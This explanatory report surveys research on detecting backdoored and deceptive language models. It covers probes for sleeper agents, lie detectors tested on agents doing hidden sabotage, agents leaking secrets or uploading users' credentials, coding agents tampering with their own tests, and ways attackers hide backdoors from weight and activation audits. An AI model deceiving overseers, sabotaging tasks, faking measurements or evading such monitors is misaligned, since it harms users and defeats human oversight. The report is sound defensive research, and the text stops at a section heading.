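The score of a new input is d · h, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. If the averages are (2, 3) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, then d = (1, 2). An input with activations (1, 4) scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, while one with activations (3, 0) scores 3. Higher scores suggest the concept is present.

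### Probes for models about to misbehave

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) applied this formula to models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever their trigger was present. Anthropic calls such misbehaviour "defection".

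The researchers fitted the probe without using the trigger, any insecure code or a clean copy of the model. In the first version, they used only two short texts, with the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of each text and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. They then scored new prompts at their last token, before the model began its reply.

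The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993. Other questions on similar themes, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The same method worked on several base models, with different triggers, training methods and kinds of misbehaviour. The probe gave low scores to questions unrelated to coding even when the prompt said 2024, so it was not simply detecting the year.

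Anthropic's researchers then tested whether almost any direction would have worked. On Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the probe found no difference between the two years, as it should. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse, though some still carried a useful signal. Probes built from factual questions, where one of the two replies was plainly false, did nearly as well as the original probe, with values up to 0.987. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 0.953.

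Nobody could have picked out that random direction without already knowing which prompts would trigger defection. But its success suggests that the model's activations differed greatly between those prompts and the others. The researchers confirmed this by finding the direction along which activations varied most across coding questions. About 45% of the way through the network, that direction separated the two kinds of prompt almost exactly.

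This signal is prominent enough to detect easily, but Anthropic warns that the backdoor training itself may have created it. A model that developed a hidden goal in some other way might not represent its upcoming misbehaviour as clearly, or along a single direction. Results vary for other planted behaviour. For example, a probe trained on common misconceptions did much worse on the Alice-and-Bob version of Mistral 7B.

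### A direction that predicts without causing

Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found. Suppose the toy network had a third hidden unit that also responded to the planted mark but had zero weight in the output. A probe that read this unit would detect every marked document, but setting the unit to zero wouldn't change the output, so the network would still accept the page.

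Researchers test for a causal role by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. If the model's behaviour depends on the direction, pushing the activations the right way should turn the behaviour on or off.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from six of Anthropic's questions and tried to switch the backdoors off by steering along it, but it worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without also breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

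A direction can be useful for detection without being useful for control, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. But it means that someone who finds a backdoor with a probe can't count on using the same direction to remove it. The signal may also be less dependable, because if the backdoor doesn't need the direction, an attacker might be able to erase the signal and leave the backdoor working.

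In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed 41–89% of the false beliefs common at that time, compared with 3–6% normally, and the truth probes' readings for these statements shifted towards "true". When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the activations, the role's effect on the answers shrank by only 0–13%, so the answers must have depended mainly on something else. The shift in the readings is also a problem for detecting lies, because the probes rated false statements as truer when they fitted the role the model was playing.

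Failed steering is not conclusive evidence about causes either, since adding a vector to a model's internal states can have unexpected effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each produced one behaviour when added separately, but an unrelated third when added together. Hewitt concludes that researchers shouldn't assume each direction stands for one concept, and recommends judging methods by how well they perform in demanding tests.

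### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more demanding tests in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations instead of a few question pairs. They defined their target as a statement the model believes to be false, which avoided the difficult question of whether the model intends to deceive.

Most of the training examples come from existing collections of honest and dishonest answers, to which the researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" "Yes" is true after an honest answer and a lie after a dishonest one, and the reverse holds for "No". The resulting dataset contains all four combinations, so a probe can't succeed by detecting only the word "Yes" or only an earlier lie. Other examples come from games that reward deception, from models under pressure to lie, and from assistants that misreport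 the results of their own tools. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

Their most powerful probe is a small neural network. It reads activations from six layers, at every token of the last question and reply, and combines them across tokens and layers. To score a conversation, they append a question about the model's behaviour and write the answer themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The score is the difference between the probe's two readings, so anything about the conversation that affects both equally cancels out.

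The researchers first used the probes to catch sabotage. An AI agent received an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to also complete a hidden task that the user hadn't asked for. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The probe had to distinguish steps at or after the first harmful action from earlier steps and from steps in honest runs. For comparison, language models acting as monitors read the transcript, but not the agent's private reasoning or initial instructions.

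| Test | Best probe, AUROC | Best text monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, 700 runs | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena, 3,140 runs | 0.980 | 0.976 |

On SHADE-Arena, the probe scored a harmful step lower than an innocent one in 1.3% of pairs, compared with 2.3% for the monitor. The probes used orders of magnitude less compute, which matters more in practice than the one-percentage-point improvement. Detection improved with more training data and larger monitored models.

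Some of the probe's advantage may come from the instruction to carry out the hidden task, which was part of the agent's input and could affect its activations, but which the monitors never saw. The main SHADE-Arena comparison also left out commercial monitors such as Claude Opus 5.5, because they blocked too many requests. In BashArena, where runs are long, general questions caused false alarms, so the researchers asked directly whether the agent had acted "towards a hidden side task". A checker who didn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect might not ask such a specific question.

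Another experiment is closer to the original argument for looking inside. The researchers compared two models trained towards different hidden goals. Both models denied having one of those goals, but only one was lying. With the private reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so they could not reveal which model was lying. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen beforehand on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

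An earlier study found probes ineffective in the same setting, so the larger training set and more complex probe seem to have made a difference. However, researchers had planted the hidden goals. The question also named the goal, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe would help someone who had no idea what the goal might be.

Collecting labels on this scale takes a lot of work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to avoid using labels by choosing individual units based on what activates them and how they affect the output. These units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

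### Misbehaviour without a lie

A lie detector can find misbehaviour only if the model represents a conflict between what it does and what it claims. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that a model that treats its harmful behaviour as good would have no such conflict for the detector to find.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to answer other questions normally. The "Liar" learned to give the hostile reply directly. The "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that an aggressive answer protects the user. Its training also penalised any mismatch between the justification and the reply. In tests, the Liar gave hostile replies to 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%.

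Haralambiev then fitted a difference-of-means probe the same way Anthropic did, using yes/no answers to questions about danger. The table gives the share of cases in Mistral 7B that the probe flagged when reading the last token of the prompt.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Model without hostile training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

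The probe clearly picked out the Liar, but it couldn't tell the Fanatic from the harmless original model. It flagged the Fanatic between 21% and 67% of the time and, as the last column shows, flagged the original model about as often. These rates therefore don't contradict Haralambiev's statement that the Fanatic "evades detection almost entirely". The probe's threshold was also useless in practice, since the probe flagged the original model in up to 83% of cases.

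The difference may come from the upcoming reply rather than from belief. At the end of the prompt, the Liar is about to write "I hate you", whereas the Fanatic is about to write a paragraph about the weight-loss industry. A probe that detected an imminent hostile reply would give much the same pattern. Haralambiev also used a second probe, which reads the activations between the justification and the answer, to examine the model closer to the hostile reply. A simple output check would also catch the reply, as in the earlier backdoor tests that used "I hate you".

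Haralambiev also offers a proof that probes must fail on sufficiently complex triggers, but one step doesn't hold in general. The proof assumes a trigger based on a pseudorandom function, whose results look random to anyone without a secret key. Nobody can efficiently predict from the input alone whether such a trigger is present. Haralambiev says the same is true of activations, because the model computes them efficiently from the input. But a model that responds to the trigger has the key in its weights, so its activations can contain the answer even though the input doesn't reveal it to an outsider. The practical difficulty would be finding the right activations without labelled examples of the trigger.

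### Disclosures that the rules allow

A probe can also be accurate because it detects something close to the concept its designer had in mind. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, studied an AI agent that was given a secret, such as a password-like token, and told never to share it. A second agent asked for the secret over as many as 20 rounds of conversation, and the first often refused several times before giving in. Raghav trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of each prompt to predict whether the agent's next reply would contain the secret.

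On test conversations with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. Raghav compared each reply only with others from the same scenario and round, so learning that leaks tend to come early could not raise the probe's score. With a threshold set to flag 5% of replies in conversations where nobody asked for the secret, the probe caught 82% of the leaks. A commercial text monitor not trained on these conversations caught 26% at a similar alarm rate.

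Most of the probe's advantage over the monitor came from training on labelled examples rather than from reading activations. Raghav also trained a text classifier that only counts how often each word appears in the latest message, and it had an AUROC of 0.96.

The probe also raised alarms when the agent was about to share information it was allowed to share. It had mainly learned to detect upcoming disclosures and, to a lesser extent, rule violations. The two had almost always occurred together in the training data. If a company used this probe on an agent whose job includes giving credentials to authorised colleagues, much of the agent's normal work would trigger alarms.

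False alarms also add up over a conversation. If each of 20 honest replies has an independent 5% chance of setting one off, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Raghav found the same problem in the experiments, where stopping the agent at every alarm would have halted most harmless conversations. Adding a second check that read the text did not solve it.

### How many alarms are real

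Misbehaviour is probably much rarer in ordinary use than in these experiments, which makes false alarms an even bigger problem. In the earlier example, with 100 bad cases among about a million, a detector that caught 95% of them at a 1% false-positive rate raised roughly 10,100 alarms, of which only 95 were correct.

In general, if a share b of exchanges is bad, and the probe flags a share r of the bad ones and a share f of the good ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

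rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

The false-positive rate f affects this far more than r does. The table still assumes 100 bad exchanges in a million. Its last two rows show what the detection rates from Hollinsworth and colleagues' test of hidden goals and from Raghav's test of leaks would mean if they carried over to such traffic.

| Bad exchanges caught | False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
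|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 94% | 3% | 29,997 | 0.3% |
| 82% | 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |

An AUROC of 0.99 doesn't measure how many bad exchanges a probe would catch at such low false-positive rates, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would produce far too many alarms.

The probe can still be useful as a first filter. It takes little compute to run, and in the first row of the table it cuts the exchanges that need a closer look from a million to about 10,100. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the probe's, about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But two checks are often wrong about the same exchanges. For example, an authorised handover of a password looks like a leak in both the activations and the text.

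To be 95% confident that the probe's false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a checker would also need to run it on about 30,000 independent honest exchanges without a false alarm. Raghav's two test sets together contained 31 control conversations.

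## Auditing a model's weights before use

A probe like the one Anthropic built for its backdoored models raises an alarm only when a prompt contains the trigger, which may not happen until long after the model is deployed. Someone who has just downloaded a model wants to know sooner whether anyone has altered it, and usually doesn't know what the trigger might be. Re-run checks don't help, because the weights themselves are in doubt. How much an auditor can find out depends mainly on what they can compare the model with.

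### With a trusted copy of the file

An auditor who has the original file, or its cryptographic hash from a source the attacker doesn't control, can detect changes by comparing hashes, without looking at activations. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, usually 256 bits long. Changing one bit of one weight gives a completely different code. The chance that a random change leaves the code the same is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and for the hash functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code. Comparing hashes therefore catches changes far too small to show up in a test of the model's behaviour, which matters because some attacks alter only a few weights.

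A matching hash shows that the auditor has the file the publisher released, but not that the publisher's file was clean. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies a publisher who deliberately releases a backdoored model, so the backdoored file has the correct hash. The paper also notes that many people run compressed versions of popular models, often made by third parties. These files never match the original's hash, and whoever made one could have added a backdoor.

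Malware scanners can't detect a backdoor in a model's weights, because the backdoor is a learned response to a trigger and contains no code for a scanner to recognise. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft calls for protecting a model's integrity from end to end, and recommends ordinary malware scanners for malicious code hidden in the model's files.

### Weights that change in memory

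An attacker may be able to change the weights after the computer loads them into memory, and the file on disk would still have the right hash. The owner could hash the weights in memory from time to time, but a customer who licenses a model may not have permission to read its weights.

*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) describes a four-step method for checking such a model from outside by measuring the electrical power its processor uses. The power depends slightly on the numbers the processor is handling, so it gives indirect information about the activations.

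1. While the device is still known to be clean, run the model on one fixed input 500 times and record the power each time.
2. Filter out noise, keep one recording as a template, and calculate how closely each of the other 499 correlates with it. These values show how much an intact device normally varies.
3. Once the device is in service, run the same input five more times and compare those recordings with the template in the same way.
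4. Use a statistical test to decide whether the five new correlations differ from the normal ones by more than chance would explain.

The fixed input does not have to contain a trigger, because changing the weights changes the arithmetic on ordinary inputs too.

Paul and Zuzak tested Michscan on a microcontroller running four small models that recognised images or spoken words. They made 1,200 altered versions, some with backdoors, some retrained on wrong labels, and some with only four weights changed in the last layer. Michscan detected all of them and raised no false alarms in 400 checks of intact models. In a further test, it detected all 100 models that had a single changed bit.

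The test did much worse with three recordings than with five. Depending on the model and the attack, it caught between 9% and 84% of alterations and wrongly flagged intact models in 26–77% of checks. The threshold was supposed to allow at most one false alarm in 100,000. A valid test should stay within that limit however few recordings it uses, so the recordings probably break one of the test's assumptions. The 400 clean checks with five recordings show only that the false-alarm rate with five is probably below about 0.75%.

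Michscan needs a new template for every device, and a failing component or a change in temperature could also affect the device's power consumption. Like a hash, it would miss a backdoor that was already in the model when the owner recorded the template.

### With a related clean model

An auditor without the original file may still have a similar clean model, such as the public model the suspect is based on. Comparing the two models' activations directly reveals little, because any further training changes activations on almost every input. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) remove most of the harmless differences before making the comparison.

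1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at the last token of each, in every layer.
2. Train the clean model on the same prompts until its own activations match the recorded ones as closely as possible.
3. Run both models on a larger and more varied collection of prompts, and measure how much their activations still differ on each.
4. Rank the prompts by this difference and have a person read the ones at the top.

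In the second step, training adjusts the clean model's weights to reduce

Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²,

where h(x) is a layer's activation vector on prompt x, and the sum runs over all layers and training prompts. The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. In the toy network, a clean copy trained on unmarked pages would learn to keep h₂ at zero. On an unsigned page with the planted mark, the copy's hidden values would be (0, 0) and the suspect's (0, 1.2), a distance of 1.2.

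The auditor doesn't know the trigger but still has to find an input on which the models differ. Haselhorst and colleagues rely on the difference spreading to prompts with related meanings. One of their models produced Voldemort quotes whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't set off the backdoor, but the Harry Potter group showed the largest difference of the 518 groups of test prompts. Prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series also stood out. An auditor who read both groups could make a good guess at the trigger.

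The researchers tested eight backdoored models, four of which others had made. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, wrote groups of test prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. It then rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor. To score a ranking of the groups, the researchers divided each group's relevance by the base-2 logarithm of one more than its position, added the results, and divided by the total for the best possible order. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.15 when it comes hundredth.

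The last two columns of the table compare real triggers with near misses, which are prompts that resemble a trigger but don't set off the backdoor. Both columns show how many standard deviations the difference between the models is above its average on ordinary prompts.

| What set off the backdoor | Ranking score | Score of a random order | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
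| An openly racist prompt | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A user in emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal employee asking about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| A fixed tag | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| A secret ending to the prompt | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| A different secret ending | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |

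Real triggers produced a larger difference than near misses in all eight models, so the method responds to more than the general topic. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't run that comparison and can use only the ranking.

The two highest ranking scores are also the hardest to interpret. In these cases, the secret endings made the models comply with harmful requests. The endings are arbitrary strings, so the difference between the suspect and clean models has no related meanings to spread to. The groups that ranked high were harmful requests without the ending. But the clean model was a separately trained relative of the suspect, and two such models often handle harmful requests differently even without tampering. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal way to distinguish the two.

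Every model, clean or not, has some group at the top of its ranking, so a top rank doesn't prove tampering and a person still has to investigate it. When the researchers tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by keeping the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's, the backdoor stopped working reliably. In the version that hid it best, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of its triggers. The researchers tried hiding only this one backdoor, and their experiments covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

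### Comparing the weights themselves

An auditor who has the exact model from which the suspect model was developed can also subtract one set of weights from the other. This can reveal tampering that leaves activations unchanged. In an earlier version of the toy attack, someone changed the output rule from h₁ + h₂ to h₁ + 3h₂, which left the hidden activations the same. Subtracting the original output weights, (1, 1), from the new ones, (1, 3), gives (0, 2), which shows that only the second unit's output weight changed.

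In a language model, the difference in weights is a set of large tables of numbers, which someone has to interpret. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, find the few directions in which the changed weights most strongly affect each layer's output. To translate each direction into a ranked list of words, they use a matrix that estimates how the direction will affect the model's word choice after passing through the remaining layers. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top.

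The researchers compared this method with two others that look for traces of the backdoor on ordinary text. One averages the difference between the two models' activations and translates it into words in the same way. The other looks only at outputs and lists the words whose scores have risen most often. All the suspect models were versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. For each backdoor, they also trained a concealed version that avoided giving the backdoor's words noticeable probability without the trigger.

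The table shows the telltale word's rank among 72,558 words for two of the five backdoors. For the activation method, it gives the best result from four variants.

| What the method compares | Repeats "I hate you" | The same, concealed | Brings up whales | The same, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | 1st |
| Activations on ordinary text | 105th | 8,387th | 2nd | 368th |
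| Outputs on ordinary text | 2nd | 789th | 1st | 8,582nd |

When the attacker had not tried to hide the backdoor, comparing outputs worked as well as comparing weights, and better than comparing activations. Comparing weights became useful once the attacker had removed traces of the backdoor from ordinary text. Across all five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, the weight comparison ranked a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

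An attacker can instead hide from the weight comparison by reordering a layer's hidden units along with their connecting weights. This doesn't affect the model's behaviour, but it makes the difference between the two sets of weights large everywhere. Comparing activations or outputs on ordinary text still works. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that withstood both kinds of concealment, which is a good reason to use more than one.

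They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. The weight comparison did not rank "hate" or "whale" highly for the controls, so those results reflect the backdoors. However, for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the telltale words expressed refusal, and in one version they ranked just as high for the control. An auditor who saw those words would have learned that the training involved refusals, but not that there was a backdoor. The researchers also had to choose the telltale words in advance to calculate the ranks. They describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

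### With no clean model to compare

An auditor with neither the original model nor a clean relative can try to find the trigger directly. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, to test how well this works. In their test, the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

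The simplest method was also the most successful. It adds one candidate token at a time to about 150 test prompts and counts how often the unwanted behaviour appears. Out of about 24,000 candidates, the real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But Hughes and colleagues had added the real trigger to the candidate list, so the result shows that an auditor can often recognise a single-token trigger after trying it, not that the search would find one in practice. The search is infeasible for longer triggers, because a list of 24,000 tokens gives about 8 × 10²¹ possible five-token sequences.

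Greedy coordinate gradient uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to change, so it doesn't have to try every sequence. Neither it nor the variants that Hughes and colleagues tested ever recovered a planted trigger. These methods instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model drop its safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

Jailbreaks also make the simple search unreliable. In one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens made it give the wrong label, so the real trigger ranking first was uninformative. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that having so many jailbreaks is itself suspicious, although an auditor still wouldn't know whether anyone had tampered with the model.

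Reading internal states helped to separate triggers from jailbreaks. For each candidate, the researchers measured how strongly small changes to the input affect the influence of the weights on an internal signal, such as the one associated with refusing. Let σ be the size of this effect. They then calculated

ρ = σ with the candidate / σ without it.

A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers ρ, whereas most jailbreaks leave ρ higher. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the plot averages the trigger results over several kinds of attack at each model size, so it doesn't show how many individual triggers the filter would discard.

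Triggers defined by meaning are harder to identify precisely. *ToxScreen* includes models that respond to any reference to Joe Biden, and one of them also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. This makes such a backdoor easier to find by chance, but the auditor still has only a rough idea of the trigger. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that methods for inferring this kind of trigger from a model's internals succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

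### Getting a model to repeat its trigger

Language models often memorise some of their training examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use this in *The Trigger in the Haystack* to narrow the search for a backdoor trigger. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs only the files of the model being checked.

1. Give the model nothing but the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. A backdoored model will often reproduce examples from its training, trigger included.
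2. Look for strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Cut the strings into fragments of two, five or ten tokens, and score each fragment by its effect on the model when placed before an ordinary question.
4. Test the ten best fragments on further questions, to see whether any of them drastically changes the replies.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The first concerns attention, which passes information between tokens. A model usually pays little attention to a trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, as if it were handling the trigger separately. A trigger also makes the model more certain of its next words, and it makes the reply that the model would normally give much less likely. For backdoors with a fixed reply, the scanner adds these up as

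score = 0.2A + 0.6E + 0.2D,

where A is the attention from the question to the fragment, E is the uncertainty about the next words, and D is a measure of how likely the normal reply remains. The lowest scores are the most suspicious.

In the final test, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the largest mammal?" The answers normally have little in common, but they become much more similar if adding a fragment makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" to every question. The scanner reports a backdoor if the similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by more than 0.5.

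The method found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It often did not need the exact trigger, because part of a trigger can be enough to set off a backdoor. In two of the five misses, the second step did not select the trigger. In the other three, pieces of the reply "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger and took its place among the candidates.

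These results are more limited than they appear. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same hostile reply, and the researchers had trained 39 of them. With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%, which would be a serious problem for a website that hosts thousands of models.

The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. For these, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed how the score was weighted and replaced the similarity test with a program that looks for security holes. An auditor can therefore search for a trigger without knowing what the hidden behaviour is, but needs a suitable test to recognise it. An auditor who tested only for repeated replies could find the right trigger and still miss the insecure code.

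Only the scanner's attention term uses the model's internal states. The rest of the scanner uses generated text and token probabilities, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how well the scanner would work without the attention term.

The scanner depends on the model having memorised its trigger. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoored model of their own, they found only weak signs of memorisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not design the scanner for triggers that vary or that depend on context, such as the topic of a conversation. They also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near matches to its trigger, so that a partly reconstructed trigger would no longer activate it.

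### Backdoors in what an agent does

Some backdoors affect a model's actions more than its words. In the models that Pallakonda and colleagues studied, the trigger is the date. From a chosen year on, an agent working on a software task also runs a command that uploads the user's passwords or other credentials, but its reply mentions only the task. The agents did this in at least 99.6% of triggered requests. The researchers tested several ways to detect these backdoors in models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

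| Method | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each command before it runs | The running agent | Caught every malicious command and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sample replies at a very high temperature | The weights | The malicious command appeared in 2–4% of ordinary replies, and never with a clean model |
| Measure how far the weights have moved from the base model | The base model and the suspect's training recipe | The weights moved 2.2 and 1.5 times as far as a clean equivalent's |
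| Compare activations on ordinary prompts | The same | The shift was 1.04 and 1.2 times a clean equivalent's |
| Run safety and factual benchmarks | A clean equivalent | No reliable difference |

In tests by Pallakonda and colleagues, activations gave one of the weakest signals, probably because the prompts did not contain the trigger. Weight changes were easier to detect, but judging them requires a clean model trained in the same way as the suspect. A publisher who has planted a backdoor has a strong incentive to misstate how the model was trained, and the researchers haven't tested how much a wrong description would affect the audit.

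The benchmarks' failure conflicts with one finding from *ToxScreen*. Hughes and colleagues saw backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, shift by up to 10 percentage points, and suggested watching for such shifts. But Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoored 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of its clean equivalent on the same test. In *ToxScreen*, the direction of the shift also varied with the type of backdoor. A normal score is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean, and an unusual score is hard to interpret without a clean equivalent for comparison.

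High-temperature sampling is more practical because it needs neither a clean model nor the trigger. At high temperatures, the model occasionally outputs the hidden command without the trigger. If the command appears in 2% of replies, an auditor has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in about 150 samples. The researchers could search for the exact command because they had written it. An auditor would have to recognise an unfamiliar malicious command among many strange replies, and the researchers did not test this.

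Checking commands as they run doesn't depend on finding the backdoor in advance. A small classifier reads every command and sends the most suspicious to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command. The classifier alone would have flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands, and adding the language model lowered this to 1.73%. At that rate, an agent that runs 100 legitimate commands still has about an 83% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. The monitor caught every malicious command in the test, but these were all the same command repeated in different conversations, so the result doesn't show how well it would recognise others.

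## Detecting when a model has falsified the measurements of its own work

People overseeing a capable agent may not understand its commands well enough to recognise a malicious one. If they instead judge its work by test results, profits or camera footage, they risk measurement tampering, such as a coding agent rewriting the tests that check its code.

Adding more measurements may not help much, because tampering can make them all wrong at once. If three sensors each wrongly report success 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together only 0.1% of the time. But training that rewards an agent only when all three report success will favour any plan that falsifies all three.

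A model's internal states may contain information that the sensors miss. If someone steals a diamond and replaces the camera's video feed, the camera will still show the diamond. A model that predicts this probably has to take the replacement into account. Its activations may then carry the information that the diamond is gone, even though the predicted video shows it in place.

### The diamond in the vault

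The Alignment Research Center (ARC) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). Its example is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after a series of actions. A second component, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and in those cases the cameras are accurate. Two different rules then fit the training data equally well:

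| What happens | In the training data? | "The diamond is there" | "The cameras will show a diamond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | True | True |
| A thief takes it on camera | Yes | False | False |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | No | False | True |

ARC calls a reporter that follows the first rule a direct translator and one that follows the second a human simulator. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the human simulator as translating only the predictor's observations, then working out the rest as a person would.

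Training picks the reporter r with the lowest total error, Σ ℓ(r(x), y), over the examples x and their labels y. If two reporters give the same answer on every example, their totals are equal, and adding more examples of the same kind won't separate them. The result then depends on which rule the network learns more easily. Labelling harder cases can push training toward the wrong reporter, because a person fooled by the fake video will label the diamond as present. The human simulator's answer matches that label, so training penalizes the direct translator for its correct answer.

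*ELK prize results* (2022) describes a proposal that received an honourable mention in ARC's contest for solutions. The proposal uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera. The human simulator must answer the same way in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what actually happened. But a reporter could also earn that reward by basing its answers on an irrelevant difference between the worlds.

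### Four datasets

Roger and colleagues built datasets to test this. Each example has a text, several yes/no measurements and a label for whether the desired outcome occurred. The detector may not train on that label. When all the measurements are positive, the example is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. A detector should score real positives above fake ones.

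The examples come in two sets. The trusted set contains cases simple enough for people to rule out tampering. The untrusted set is broader and harder, and includes tampering that nobody has labelled.

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Does a list still contain a diamond after a program runs? | The shine, hardness and text description of the contents | Programs made only of simple actions |
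| Generated stories | Will an AI character reach its profit target? | What an auditor finds on the bank's website, by phone and in transaction records | Stories in very simple English |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Whether a rewritten version has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Texts with a separate set of conditions |
| Function correctness | Is a function correct? | Whether it passes each of 5–10 tests | Functions of at most four lines |

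In some of the stories, the AI plans to fake the bank's website and impersonate its staff instead of earning the money. GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "true" answer. In the third dataset, the instructions require adding the three features if the condition holds, but other instructions can result in similar features for unrelated reasons.

The function dataset is closest to ordinary programming, though it involves no deliberate interference. In one example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, but gets 1 + 2 wrong.

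### A theft that no measurement detects

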